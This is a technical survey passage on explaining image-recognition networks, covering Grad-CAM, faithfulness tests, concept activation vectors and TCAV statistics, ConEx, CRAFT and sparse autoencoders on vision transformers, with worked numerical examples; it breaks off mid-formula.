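# Concept-based explanation, interpretable attention and reliability measures in image-recognition networks

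## How image classifiers decide and what an explanation must show

An image classifier takes in a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label with millions of learned numbers called weights, and people cannot interpret any single weight. Researchers in explainable AI try to let people inspect these decisions. For a given photograph and label, they ask which concepts the network used, where in the image the evidence came from, and whether anyone can rely on that particular decision. A concept is a property of an image that people can name or recognise, such as "striped" or "has a red wing". Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) similarly say in *xAI-CV*, a survey of the field, that an explanation should show the evidence, signal when the network is uncertain, and help a user such as a doctor find the cause of an error.

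### From pixels to a label

A male red-winged blackbird is black with a red patch on the shoulder. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, an image classifier receives a photograph of this bird as 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds the products. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour. Each later layer applies its own filters to the maps from the layer before, so a position in a late map depends on a larger piece of the image and can respond to something like a wing. The late maps are coarse (14 by 14 positions in VGG, an older CNN), but they still have a spatial layout.

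Many CNNs then average each feature map over all its positions, which leaves one number per map. This list of numbers is the feature vector, and the part of the network that produces it, usually pretrained on a large general collection of images, is the backbone. A linear layer multiplies every feature by a weight for each class and adds up:

score of class c = Σₖ wₖ × (average of feature map k), with a separate set of weights w for each class

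This raw score is the class's logit. A final function, the softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the outputs are positive and sum to one. With only three species on the list and logits of 6, 4 and 1, the probabilities would be about 88%, 12% and under 1%. People often take the largest probability as the network's confidence, but the probabilities sum to one even if the photograph shows none of the listed species.

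### Vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which drops the sliding filters. It cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the blackbird photograph becomes 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, the patch token. The network adds a learned vector for the patch's position in the image, since nothing else in the sequence records it. It also puts a class token in front of the patch tokens. This token belongs to no patch and starts with the same learned value for every photograph. The base model passes all 197 tokens through 12 layers. In the fine-tuned classifier, a linear layer computes the logits from the final state of the class token alone, so information from the patches can affect the label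 only if it first reaches that token.

It travels by self-attention, a mechanism that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the core of a translation system. Each token yields three vectors through three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much the first takes from the second, and the value is what it takes. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the layer computes

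Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

In the attention formula softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, here a 197 by 197 table of match scores. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key vector, keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish and learning slows. The softmax turns each row of the table into weights that sum to one. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of all the value vectors, which the layer adds to the token's existing vector. The class token's row contains one weight per patch, and drawing those weights over the photograph produces an attention map.

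A layer computes attention several times in parallel, using heads that each have their own matrices. The base ViT has 12 heads per layer. Having several heads lets the layer pick up different relations at different positions, which a single head would blend into one average. The layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by another matrix, and a small network then processes each token separately.

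Attention makes it hard to tell where in the image the evidence came from. A CNN has locality built into every layer, but in a ViT any token can draw on any other, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads in the lowest layers that already gathered information from most of the image. By the last layer, the token at the position of the wing may hold information about the beak, or about the reeds behind the bird. Attention weights also do not depend on the class being explained, so the same map accompanies the logit for "blackbird" and the logit for "sparrow". *In Transformer We Trust* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reports that attention rollout, which multiplies the maps of successive layers together, gives noisy results on images and also fails to separate one class from another.

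### What a heatmap leaves out

A saliency map is a heatmap of the image regions that a method credits for a decision. The standard example is Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It starts from the logit y of a chosen class and the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on of the last convolutional layer. For every position in every map it computes the gradient, meaning how fast y would rise if the value there rose a little. Averaging the gradients over the positions of map k gives that map a weight αₖ. The heatmap is then

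ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, so that only regions that speak for the class remain. Stretched to the size of the photograph, this is the familiar coloured blob. In a CNN that ends in averaging and a linear layer, αₖ is just the class weight wₖ up to a constant factor. In other networks it is a linear approximation to everything that happens after the feature maps.

Suppose the heatmap for "red-winged blackbird" covers the bird's wing. The heatmap for "Brewer's blackbird", a species whose males are glossy black all over, might cover the same wing, even though the first class gives high weight to a red patch and the second to black feathers. The two heatmaps could look alike because summing over k adds up the contributions of all the features at each position, and the total doesn't show which features they came from. Even within a single class, the heatmap doesn't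 show whether the wing counted for its colour or its shape.

Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged that their Grad-CAM heatmap easily located the cat in a photograph but left it unclear why the network had chosen "tiger cat" in particular. Nguyen and colleagues list the lack of concepts among the main limits of saliency maps, since a highlighted region might mean "bird beak" or just "bright area". Concept-based explanations are meant to supply this missing information. One approach finds a concept as a direction in a trained network's feature space (a concept activation vector), and another builds a network that scores named concepts before it predicts the class (a concept bottleneck model).

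### Explaining afterwards or building the explanation in

Grad-CAM is a post-hoc explanation, computed for an existing network without changing it. A network is interpretable by design if its explanation is a step in its computation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explaining opaque models after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practices in fields such as medicine and criminal justice, and that people should design interpretable models instead.

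The reasoning for building explanations into a network is clearest in *Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021). A post-hoc method is a separate algorithm, so its output may have little to do with the network it is supposed to describe. If a network decides on the basis of its explanation, they wrote, that explanation is trustworthy without doubt. This conclusion is too strong, because a score's place in the computation guarantees that the network used it, but not that it means what its label says. For example, a network may use a score labelled "red wing" to choose the species even though the score also carries information about the background.

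The main argument for explaining networks without altering them has been that alterations can require retraining and reduce accuracy. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, worked only on networks with one particular final stage, so researchers had to alter and retrain a VGG network to use it. This raised the network's error rate on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, by about three percentage points. Grad-CAM didn't require changes to the network, so it didn't affect the network's accuracy.

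### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network actually used, while plausibility is how sensible it looks to a person. An explanation can have one without the other. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, showed a photograph of two birds to ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, which gave "person" a score of 39%. Their saliency method placed most of the evidence for "person" on the left-hand bird. No human annotator would mark that region as a person, yet it may well be where the mistake came from. For the same reason, they rejected scoring heatmaps against hand-drawn boxes around objects. If a network recognises cows by the grass, a faithful heatmap covers the grass and scores badly because the grass is outside the box around the cow.

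The best-known case of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They examined Guided Backpropagation, which follows the gradient of a logit back to the pixels, discards negative values on the way, and produces crisp outlines of the object. They applied it to a network trained on ImageNet and a photograph of a junco, a small sparrow-like bird, while replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, block by block from the output down, until none were left. The junco's outline remained visible throughout. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced very similar pictures.

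Grad-CAM's heatmap alone did not show why the network labelled the cat a tiger cat, so Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied it by the Guided Backpropagation map, which brought out the stripes. Adebayo and colleagues found that this combined method failed in the same way. The stripes were already in the photograph, so the combined map would probably have shown them whatever the network had learned.

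### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers now call the procedure with the junco the model-randomisation test. An explanation that depends on what a network learned should change when the network's learned weights are randomised, and researchers measure the change by correlating the maps from before and after. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Some other methods gave mixed results. Their maps still looked like the bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values had almost immediately fallen to zero correlation with the original. A companion test trains a second network on randomly shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

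Failing this test is less conclusive than it first seemed, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed, as did plain gradients. Passing is also weak evidence, since a map could depend on the model's weights and still highlight the wrong region. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a modified ViT whose maps change greatly under randomisation, and treats this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the result supports only the narrower claim that the maps depend on the weights.

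The other common check changes the image and measures how the prediction responds. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores for this, deletion and insertion. For deletion, the tester removes the pixels that the explanation ranked most important first and plots the probability of the class. A small area under the curve is good because it means the probability fell quickly. For insertion, the tester starts from an empty or blurred canvas and adds the most important pixels first, so a large area is good.

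Removing a pixel means replacing it with something else, and the replacement can itself affect the result. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas could lead a classifier to answer "balloon". In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images and found that the methods' ranking on the deletion test changed with the replacement used. They also proved that this happens for a plain linear model. Setting a pixel to zero changes such a model's output by the weight times the pixel's value, so methods that rank pixels by that product score best. Adding random noise changes the output by the weight times the noise, regardless of the pixel's value, so other methods score best.

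Insertion rankings were more stable, but for a bad reason: about 80% of the score came from steps at which the image was still far from anything in the training data, so the score mostly rewarded making the image familiar to the network quickly. None of the tested fill-ins removed the information while keeping the image natural. With most of them, the network still confidently labeled an image made entirely of fill-in.

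Researchers still use both scores, with precautions. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages them over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area and repeats the evaluation with two kinds of replacement. Averaging makes it harder to choose a replacement that favours a particular method, but it doesn't solve the problem if all the replacements are unnatural. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) interprets a high insertion score as showing only that the retained pixels were enough to produce the prediction along that particular sequence of altered images. The score doesn't show how the network computed the prediction from those pixels.

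### The bird photographs behind much of the evidence

Neither kind of check can show whether a network used the concept "red wing". That requires images in which people have recorded which birds have red wings, and much of the research relies on one such collection, CUB-200-2011. Caltech, which hosts it, lists 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with 15 part locations, a box around the bird and 312 yes-or-no attributes. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. The photographs came from Flickr, and *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011) reports that several workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, filtered the images and annotations.

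Researchers can use the attributes to compare a network's concept scores with human judgements, and the part locations to check whether the evidence for "red wing" came from the wing. The collection is small. The usual division, as TensorFlow distributes it, has 5,994 training and 5,794 test images, or about 30 training photographs per species, so nearly everyone starts from a pretrained backbone. Caltech warns that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet may therefore have been trained on some of the test images, which may make the accuracy figures somewhat too high.

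## Testing a trained network for a named concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a post-hoc method for testing whether a named concept matters to a network. The user supplies pictures of a concept, such as stripes. The method estimates whether the logit for a class, such as "zebra", would rise if the network's activations moved slightly towards that concept. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's labels. For some tests, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from an image search.

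### From example pictures to a score

The user collects pictures that show the concept and random pictures as negatives. The network processes each picture up to a chosen layer, and the user records the layer's activation, which is all of its output numbers written as one vector. At the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, this vector has 100,352 entries. A linear classifier then learns to separate the concept's activations from the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the concept's side.

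The classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures gives a rough idea of whether the layer encodes the concept. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate at every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers. But a layer can encode a concept that has no effect on the network's classification, so the test needs a second step.

Let f(x) be the activation for image x, let h(a) be the class logit that the rest of the network computes from an activation a, and let v be the CAV scaled to length one. The sensitivity of the logit to the concept is the directional derivative

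S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

This is the rate at which the logit changes as the activation moves from its present position in the direction of the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which that rate is positive:

TCAV = (number of images of the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images of the class)

Suppose a layer has three features, the rest of the network computes h(a) = a₁a₂ − a₃, and the CAV for "striped" is v = (0.8, 0, 0.6). The gradient at any activation is (a₂, a₁, −1). For four zebra images the calculation is:

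| Image | Activation f(x) | Gradient ∇h | Sensitivity S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |
| B | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 2, −1) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| C | (1, 0.5, 3) | (0.5, 1, −1) | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| D | (3, 3, 1) | (3, 3, −1) | 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. For image A, a step of length 0.01 along v moves the activation to (1.008, 2, 0.006) and raises the logit from 2 to 2.01, which matches the sensitivity of 1.0.

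### Ruling out a meaningless direction

Even two random sets of pictures produce a CAV, because a linear classifier can almost always separate a few dozen points in a space of 100,000 dimensions. A meaningless direction can also get a perfect score. If the network only averages and applies a linear layer after the chosen point, the gradient is the same for every image. Every image then has the same sensitivity, so the score can only be 0 or 1, and about half of all random directions would score 1.

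Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random negatives each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no consistent effect. This test eliminated "dotted", which had a high score for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet, an older CNN. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) uses a variant that compares the results for concept pictures with those for random images, so it doesn't need to assume that meaningless directions average 0.5.

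The t-test against 0.5 is lenient. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, a mean of 0.53 over 500 runs would pass easily, although the concept would favour the class in barely more than half of its images. Every run also uses the same concept pictures, so passing doesn't show that a different set of striped photographs would give the same result.

### What a high score means

To check TCAV against something close to a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a caption written on them. The captions were reliable for some networks and often wrong for others. Accuracy on photographs without captions indicated how much each network relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV agreed. For cucumbers, the TCAV score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable,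 and so did accuracy without captions. Fifty people who saw saliency maps for some of the same networks identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish two very different cues, but a picture and a caption are much easier to tell apart than "red" and "wing", for example.

It is harder to know what a CAV stands for with ordinary photographs. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) repeated one of the GoogLeNet experiments and found that "striped" was important for the class "ladybug" in later layers. Ladybugs have spots, and Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that the stripes are blades of grass in the photographs. Kim and colleagues saw a similar association when they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO". The top three were pinstripes, probably because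 the photographs of CEOs showed suits and ties.

A high score for stripes means only that, for most images of the class, the logit would rise if the activation moved slightly along the CAV. It doesn't show that the network detects stripes as people understand them, since the CAV may also represent grass or fabric. It also doesn't show that stripes produced the decision. If an image already has so many stripes that more would make no difference, its sensitivity is close to zero even though the stripes may have determined the decision. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) partly addresses this by moving the activation a finite distance along the CAV and measuring how the prediction changes, but the shifted activation may be one that no real photograph produces.

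The score also doesn't reflect the size of each sensitivity. Image D in the example is nine times as sensitive as image B, but each counts once. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* averages the sensitivities instead, which gives 0.7 for the four zebras. That average depends on the scale of the layer's activations, so it is harder to compare between layers than a share between 0 and 1.

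TCAV scores can help find a network's errors. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, one type of aneurysm had a relatively high score, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade. The network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted said she would want the network to give that sign less weight.

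### Which direction stands for the concept

A classifier looks for the direction that best separates two sets of pictures, and this need not be the direction in which the concept varies. Suppose a layer has two features. Stripes raise the first by one unit and don't affect the second, but both vary with the brightness of the photograph, so that each has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The mean striped activation minus the mean random activation is then (1, 0). A classifier can do better by subtracting some of the second feature, because that cancels the effect of brightness. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier, has the normal

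Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ_r)

where μ_c and μ_r are the means of the concept and random activations and Σ is the covariance within each group. Here this is proportional to (1, −0.8). If the gradient of the class logit is (0.5, 1), the difference of means gives a sensitivity of 0.5, while the classifier's normal gives 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 before scaling. The two methods would lead to opposite conclusions about stripes.

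This is an argument for using the difference of means, as several recent methods do. But anything else that differs on average between the two sets also becomes part of the direction. If the striped photographs were also brighter, the CAV would partly represent brightness.

FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the mean of all activations from the mean of the concept's activations, which gives the same direction as the difference between the means of the concept and comparison groups. They show that it matches Fisher's discriminant if both groups are Gaussian and vary equally in every direction. It should also come close to a support vector machine (SVM), the usual classifier for CAVs, when there are far more dimensions than pictures. They call these assumptions strong, and the brightness example violates them.

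The two kinds of CAV were similar when Schmalwasser and colleagues compared them on networks trained on ImageNet, with 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones per CAV. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged between 0.81 and 0.90 depending on the network. FastCAV was 46 times faster on average. For ResNet-50, it computed a CAV in about a second, while the SVM took more than two minutes. FastCAV was also more stable when only the random pictures changed. Its CAVs for ResNet-50 had an average cosine similarity to one another of 0.82, compared with 0.40 for the SVM's. Some of the SVM's instability came from randomness in its training procedure. Both methods separated the concept pictures from the random ones about equally well, but accuracy can't be used to choose between the directions, because in the brightness example the direction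 that separates the groups best is the misleading one.

### The influence of the negatives and the layer

A CAV depends on the negatives as much as on the concept pictures. When it is computed as a difference of means, μ_c − μ_r, any shift in μ_r, the mean activation of the random negatives, moves the CAV by the same amount in the opposite direction. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) describes a CAV as relative because it points from the activations of one concept to those of another.

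Kim and colleagues noted that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar concept activation vectors (CAVs). To separate such concepts, they used images of one as the negative examples for the other, or contrasted stripes with a mixture of dots and mesh. The resulting score measures whether stripes count towards the class more than dots and mesh do, not whether stripes matter at all.

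The same dependence makes CAVs open to manipulation. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derived the mean and covariance of several kinds of CAV and showed that a simple attack can exploit the rather arbitrary choice of negative examples. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* had already studied attacks on TCAV, which can produce false findings like the one in its title. An auditor who lets a developer choose the example pictures therefore gives the developer some control over the result. Fixing both the concept and negative examples in advance would remove the easiest way to manipulate it.

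Choices made in good faith, such as which pictures and which layer to use, can also matter a great deal. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, review earlier findings that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different picture collections, that their direction can change with the concept's position in the image, and that they are inconsistent from layer to layer. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the ease of detecting a concept also changes between layers. When they tracked texture concepts through the training of a ResNet-50, "wave" ranked first in the first block of layers and 32nd in the last. Reporting scores for several layers at least makes such differences visible, and a conclusion that holds at only one layer deserves suspicion.

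### Scores that change from run to run

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much a CAV varies when only the random negatives change. They proved, under mild assumptions, that its variance falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random negatives. Their experiments with CNNs, a ViT and networks for text and tables showed the same pattern. In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew.

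Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to images whose sensitivity is close to zero. In the worked example, turning the CAV by less than nine degrees, to about (0.70, 0, 0.71), changes image B's sensitivity from 0.2 to −0.01. The other three images keep their signs, but this one change lowers the TCAV score from 0.75 to 0.5. If an image's true sensitivity is exactly zero, its estimated sign remains unstable however much data is used, because even a tiny error can make the estimate positive or negative. They therefore recommend using one large random set to get a stable direction. For a stable score, they recommend splitting the pictures into several smaller sets, computing a CAV from each, and averaging the scores.

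In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) challenge the advice to split. They replace each image's value of 0 or 1 with a graded value, Φ(αS(x)), where S(x) is the sensitivity for image x and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as almost 1 and a strongly negative one as almost 0, but a sensitivity of zero counts as 1/2. The parameter α controls how sharply the value changes around zero, and as α goes to infinity the score becomes ordinary TCAV.

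In one model, the measured sensitivity for a single image is normally distributed around its true value μ with variance σ²/N, where N is the number of pictures used to train the concept activation vector (CAV). An ordinary vote is 1 if the measured sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is 1 with probability p = Φ(√N μ/σ) and has variance p(1 − p). At μ = 0 this variance is 1/4 however large N is. Splitting the N pictures into s batches and averaging the votes divides the variance of the average by about s, but each batch gives a noisier CAV, which moves the expected score towards 1/2. For example, if √N μ/σ is 2, the expected score is 0.98 with one CAV trained on all the pictures and 0.74 with ten batches.

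The analysis leads to two choices of α:

- α* = √(N/(s − 1))/σ gives the same expected score as averaging over s batches, but needs only one CAV and never has a larger variance. For a neutral concept the variance is about a third lower, which reduces the typical fluctuation by roughly a fifth.
- α† = √N/σ turns the vote into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming that all values of μ were equally likely beforehand.

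Noise differs between images, so for a whole class the method divides each sensitivity by its own standard deviation τ(x), calculated from the covariance of the CAV. With α†, the class score is the average of Φ(S(x)/τ(x)). If τ were 0.2 for all four zebras, this graded score would fall from 0.75 to 0.63 after the small rotation, whereas the ordinary score falls to 0.5. The guarantee for α* also holds for whole classes if the CAV is normally distributed and its covariance is known. In practice the user must estimate the covariance, so the guarantee may not hold exactly.

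Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on CUB-200-2011 with a pretrained ResNet-18, using ten attributes and ten species and drawing 250 CAVs for each setting. The version with α* had the lowest variance and stayed close to the average over five batches, while ordinary TCAV varied most. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the practical benefit is mainly in scores near 0.5. The results are consistent with Wenkmann and Garreau's finding that averaging over batches beats a single CAV when votes are yes or no, and they show that a graded vote can provide the same benefit without splitting the data.

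The choice of reference caused a larger problem. Some attributes are common in certain species and absent in others, so a CAV for an attribute may partly represent those species. Schnoor and colleagues built a second reference direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the differences. The share of images with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between this direction and the one from all the birds pooled. A smoother vote reduces the noise in a score, but it can't correct a CAV that partly represents species instead of the attribute.

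### Heatmaps for individual concepts

TCAV describes a whole class and doesn't show where in an image a concept appears. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses CAVs to make saliency maps. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, and a segmentation model outlines them in the photographs. To compute the CAV for an attribute, ConEx takes the mean activation of 100 outlined regions showing it and subtracts the mean of 100 regions showing other concepts. Using regions instead of whole photographs keeps much of the background out of the CAV, which should help with cases like grass behind a ladybird.

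ConEx then averages the CAV over positions to get one weight c_j for each feature map A_j, and computes

M(x) = ReLU(Σ_j c_j A_j(x))

This has the same form as Grad-CAM, but the weights come from a concept instead of a class. ConEx rescales M to between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by a map of relevance to the class. Layer-wise relevance propagation produces this map by distributing the logit backwards through the network. Finally, ConEx blanks out each concept's region, measures the relative drop in the class probability, and sums the concept maps using these drops as weights.

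On CUB with ResNet-50, ConEx scored 59.5 on insertion, where higher is better, and 8.2 on deletion, where lower is better. The next-best method scored 58.1 and 9.2, and Grad-CAM 55.7 and 12.6. The deletion comparison somewhat favours ConEx, because ConEx sets its weights by removing regions and measuring the drop in probability. FunnyBirds, a benchmark that intervenes on individual parts of birds, is a more independent test, and ConEx led there by 0.02 to 0.04 on three measures. In a study with 58 participants, people matched a highlighted concept to the correct one of five explanations 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE, an older method that finds concepts automatically. ConEx provides saliency maps for CNNs but only CAVs for ViTs, because a ViT's patch token can hold information from elsewhere in the image.

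Elisha and colleagues interpret the insertion and deletion results as a sign that ConEx effectively excludes spurious correlations. But if the network relies on a spurious correlation, the explanation should include it. ConEx takes its concepts from a language model's description of the class and selects them partly by how well they cover the object, so it could produce a map of horns and hooves for a network that recognises cows by the grass.

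## Finding a network's concepts without labels

TCAV tests only the concepts a user supplies, and ConEx only those a language model lists. If a network recognises freight cars by the graffiti on them, neither method will reveal this unless "graffiti" is among those concepts. Concept discovery starts from the network's activations instead. It looks for patterns that recur across many images and leaves people to work out what each pattern means.

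Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues introduced ACE, an early method of this kind, in *Towards Automatic Concept-Based Explanations* (2019). ACE cuts images of one class into segments at several scales, so a segment may be a patch of feathers or a whole wing. It resizes every segment to the network's input size, fills the area around it with a plain colour, and records the activation at a chosen layer. It then clusters the activations, discards outliers such as clusters that come from a single image, and gives each remaining cluster a TCAV score.

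The fill colour may affect the activations, and discarding outliers loses information, as Fel, Picard and colleagues pointed out in *CRAFT* (2023). Each segment can also belong to only one cluster, so a segment showing a red patch on a black wing counts towards "red" or "black", but not both.

### Concepts as factors of a matrix

Most later methods let an image contain several concepts in different amounts. With the activations of many image crops stacked as the rows of a matrix A, they look for two smaller matrices such that

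A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a concept's direction in feature space, and each row of U lists how strongly one crop shows each concept. This is a form of dictionary learning. A good fit alone doesn't determine the concepts, because replacing U and W with UR and W(R⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix R, leaves the product UWᵀ unchanged. The concepts a method finds therefore depend largely on how it constrains U and W.

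Suppose a layer has three features. One crop shows only a red patch and has the activation (2, 0, 1), another shows only stripes and has (0, 2, 1), and a third shows both and has (2, 2, 2). Four common methods could explain these crops as follows:

| Method | Constraint | Directions | Strengths in the crop with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Each crop has strength 1 for one concept and 0 for the rest | (2, 1, 1.5), (0, 2, 1) | 1, 0 |
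| Principal components, without centring | Directions are perpendicular, strengths can be negative | (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 0) | 2, 0 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative numbers in U or W | (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1) | 1, 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder with one active concept per crop | Few non-zero strengths per crop, but many directions | (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1), (2, 2, 2) | 0, 0, 1 |

Clustering has to group the mixed crop with one of the others, which distorts that cluster's direction. Principal components reproduce all three crops exactly, but the second direction means "red minus stripes", and the striped crop has a coefficient of −1 for it. NMF recovers the two original concepts because it can only add concepts together. The sparse autoencoder learns the combination as a separate concept, but it could have found the same directions as NMF if it had been allowed two active concepts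 per crop.

### How CRAFT finds, ranks and locates concepts

CRAFT finds concepts using non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). The user collects images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because leaving out the mistakes could hide the biases that cause them. CRAFT takes random crops of these images and resizes them, so it doesn't need a fill colour, and modern networks have usually seen crops in training. For a CNN, it averages each crop's feature maps over all positions, which gives one row of a matrix A. It then fits A ≈ UWᵀ by minimising the squared error with both factors non-negative, where W holds the concepts and U holds their strengths in each crop. For a new image, it keeps W fixed and solves only for the strengths.

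The choice of layer matters because a late layer can merge things that people would consider separate. CRAFT addresses this by recursively splitting a concept into sub-concepts. It selects the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, participants usually thought that a crop fitted its sub-concept better than the broader parent concept.

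As with a CAV, finding a direction doesn't show that it affects the prediction, so each concept also needs an importance score. Fel and colleagues avoided TCAV's gradients, which tend to be noisier the further the layer is from the output. Their method multiplies each concept strength by a random number, or mask, rebuilds the activation, and records the resulting logit Y. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

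Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every other concept's mask is fixed. Suppose the class logit in the three-feature example is the first feature minus the second plus the third. One unit of "red" adds 3 to the logit and one unit of "stripes" subtracts 1. For the mixed crop, Y = 3M₁ − M₂, and if the masks are independent with equal variance, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. The index ranks red above stripes, but it doesn't show that stripes lower the logit. The index also includes interactions between concepts. If Y were M₁ × M₂, with masks uniform between 0 and 1, each concept would get 4/7, because each has an effect only when the other is present.

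To show where a concept appears, CRAFT needs to know how its strength changes with each pixel. The difficulty is that the strengths come from an optimisation problem and not from a formula. At the best fit, though, small changes to the positive strengths no longer reduce the error. If W₊ contains the directions of the concepts with positive strength, a small change δ in the activation changes those strengths by

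δW₊(W₊ᵀW₊)⁻¹

as long as the same concepts stay positive. CRAFT obtains such derivatives by implicit differentiation of the conditions for the best fit, and ordinary backpropagation carries them on to the pixels. Existing saliency methods can then produce a map for "concept 3" just as they would for a class.

### Sparse autoencoders on vision transformers

CRAFT requires non-negative activations, which CNNs with ReLU have and ViTs generally do not. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have no such requirement. A common version computes

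z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

where x is an activation and b a learned offset. The encoder matrix W_enc turns the activation into a long list of scores, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the scores that remain. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². The vector z plays the part of a row of U, and the columns of W_dec are the concept directions, usually called features. There can be many more of them than the layer has dimensions, and a trained encoder finds the strengths in an image with one matrix multiplication.

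*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to every layer of three vision transformers. One was trained on class labels, CLIP was trained to match photographs with captions, and DINOv2 was trained on images alone. The researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated SAE features and individual neurons without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons at every layer, although less so in the middle of the network.

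The researchers also labelled about 6,600 features by hand. Features in early layers mostly responded to colours, lines and other local patterns, and those in later layers to objects and their parts. Some reflected how a ViT divides the image into patches. For example, a feature for L-shaped corners responded only when the corner fell within one patch.

The residual replacement model connects these features into an account of a decision. The residual stream is the running vector that each token carries through the network and to which every layer adds. At each layer, the model replaces this vector with SAE features and an error term for whatever the SAE missed, and averages each feature over all tokens. It then estimates the importance of a link from feature u to a later feature d as

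I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d)(∂d/∂u)(u − u′)

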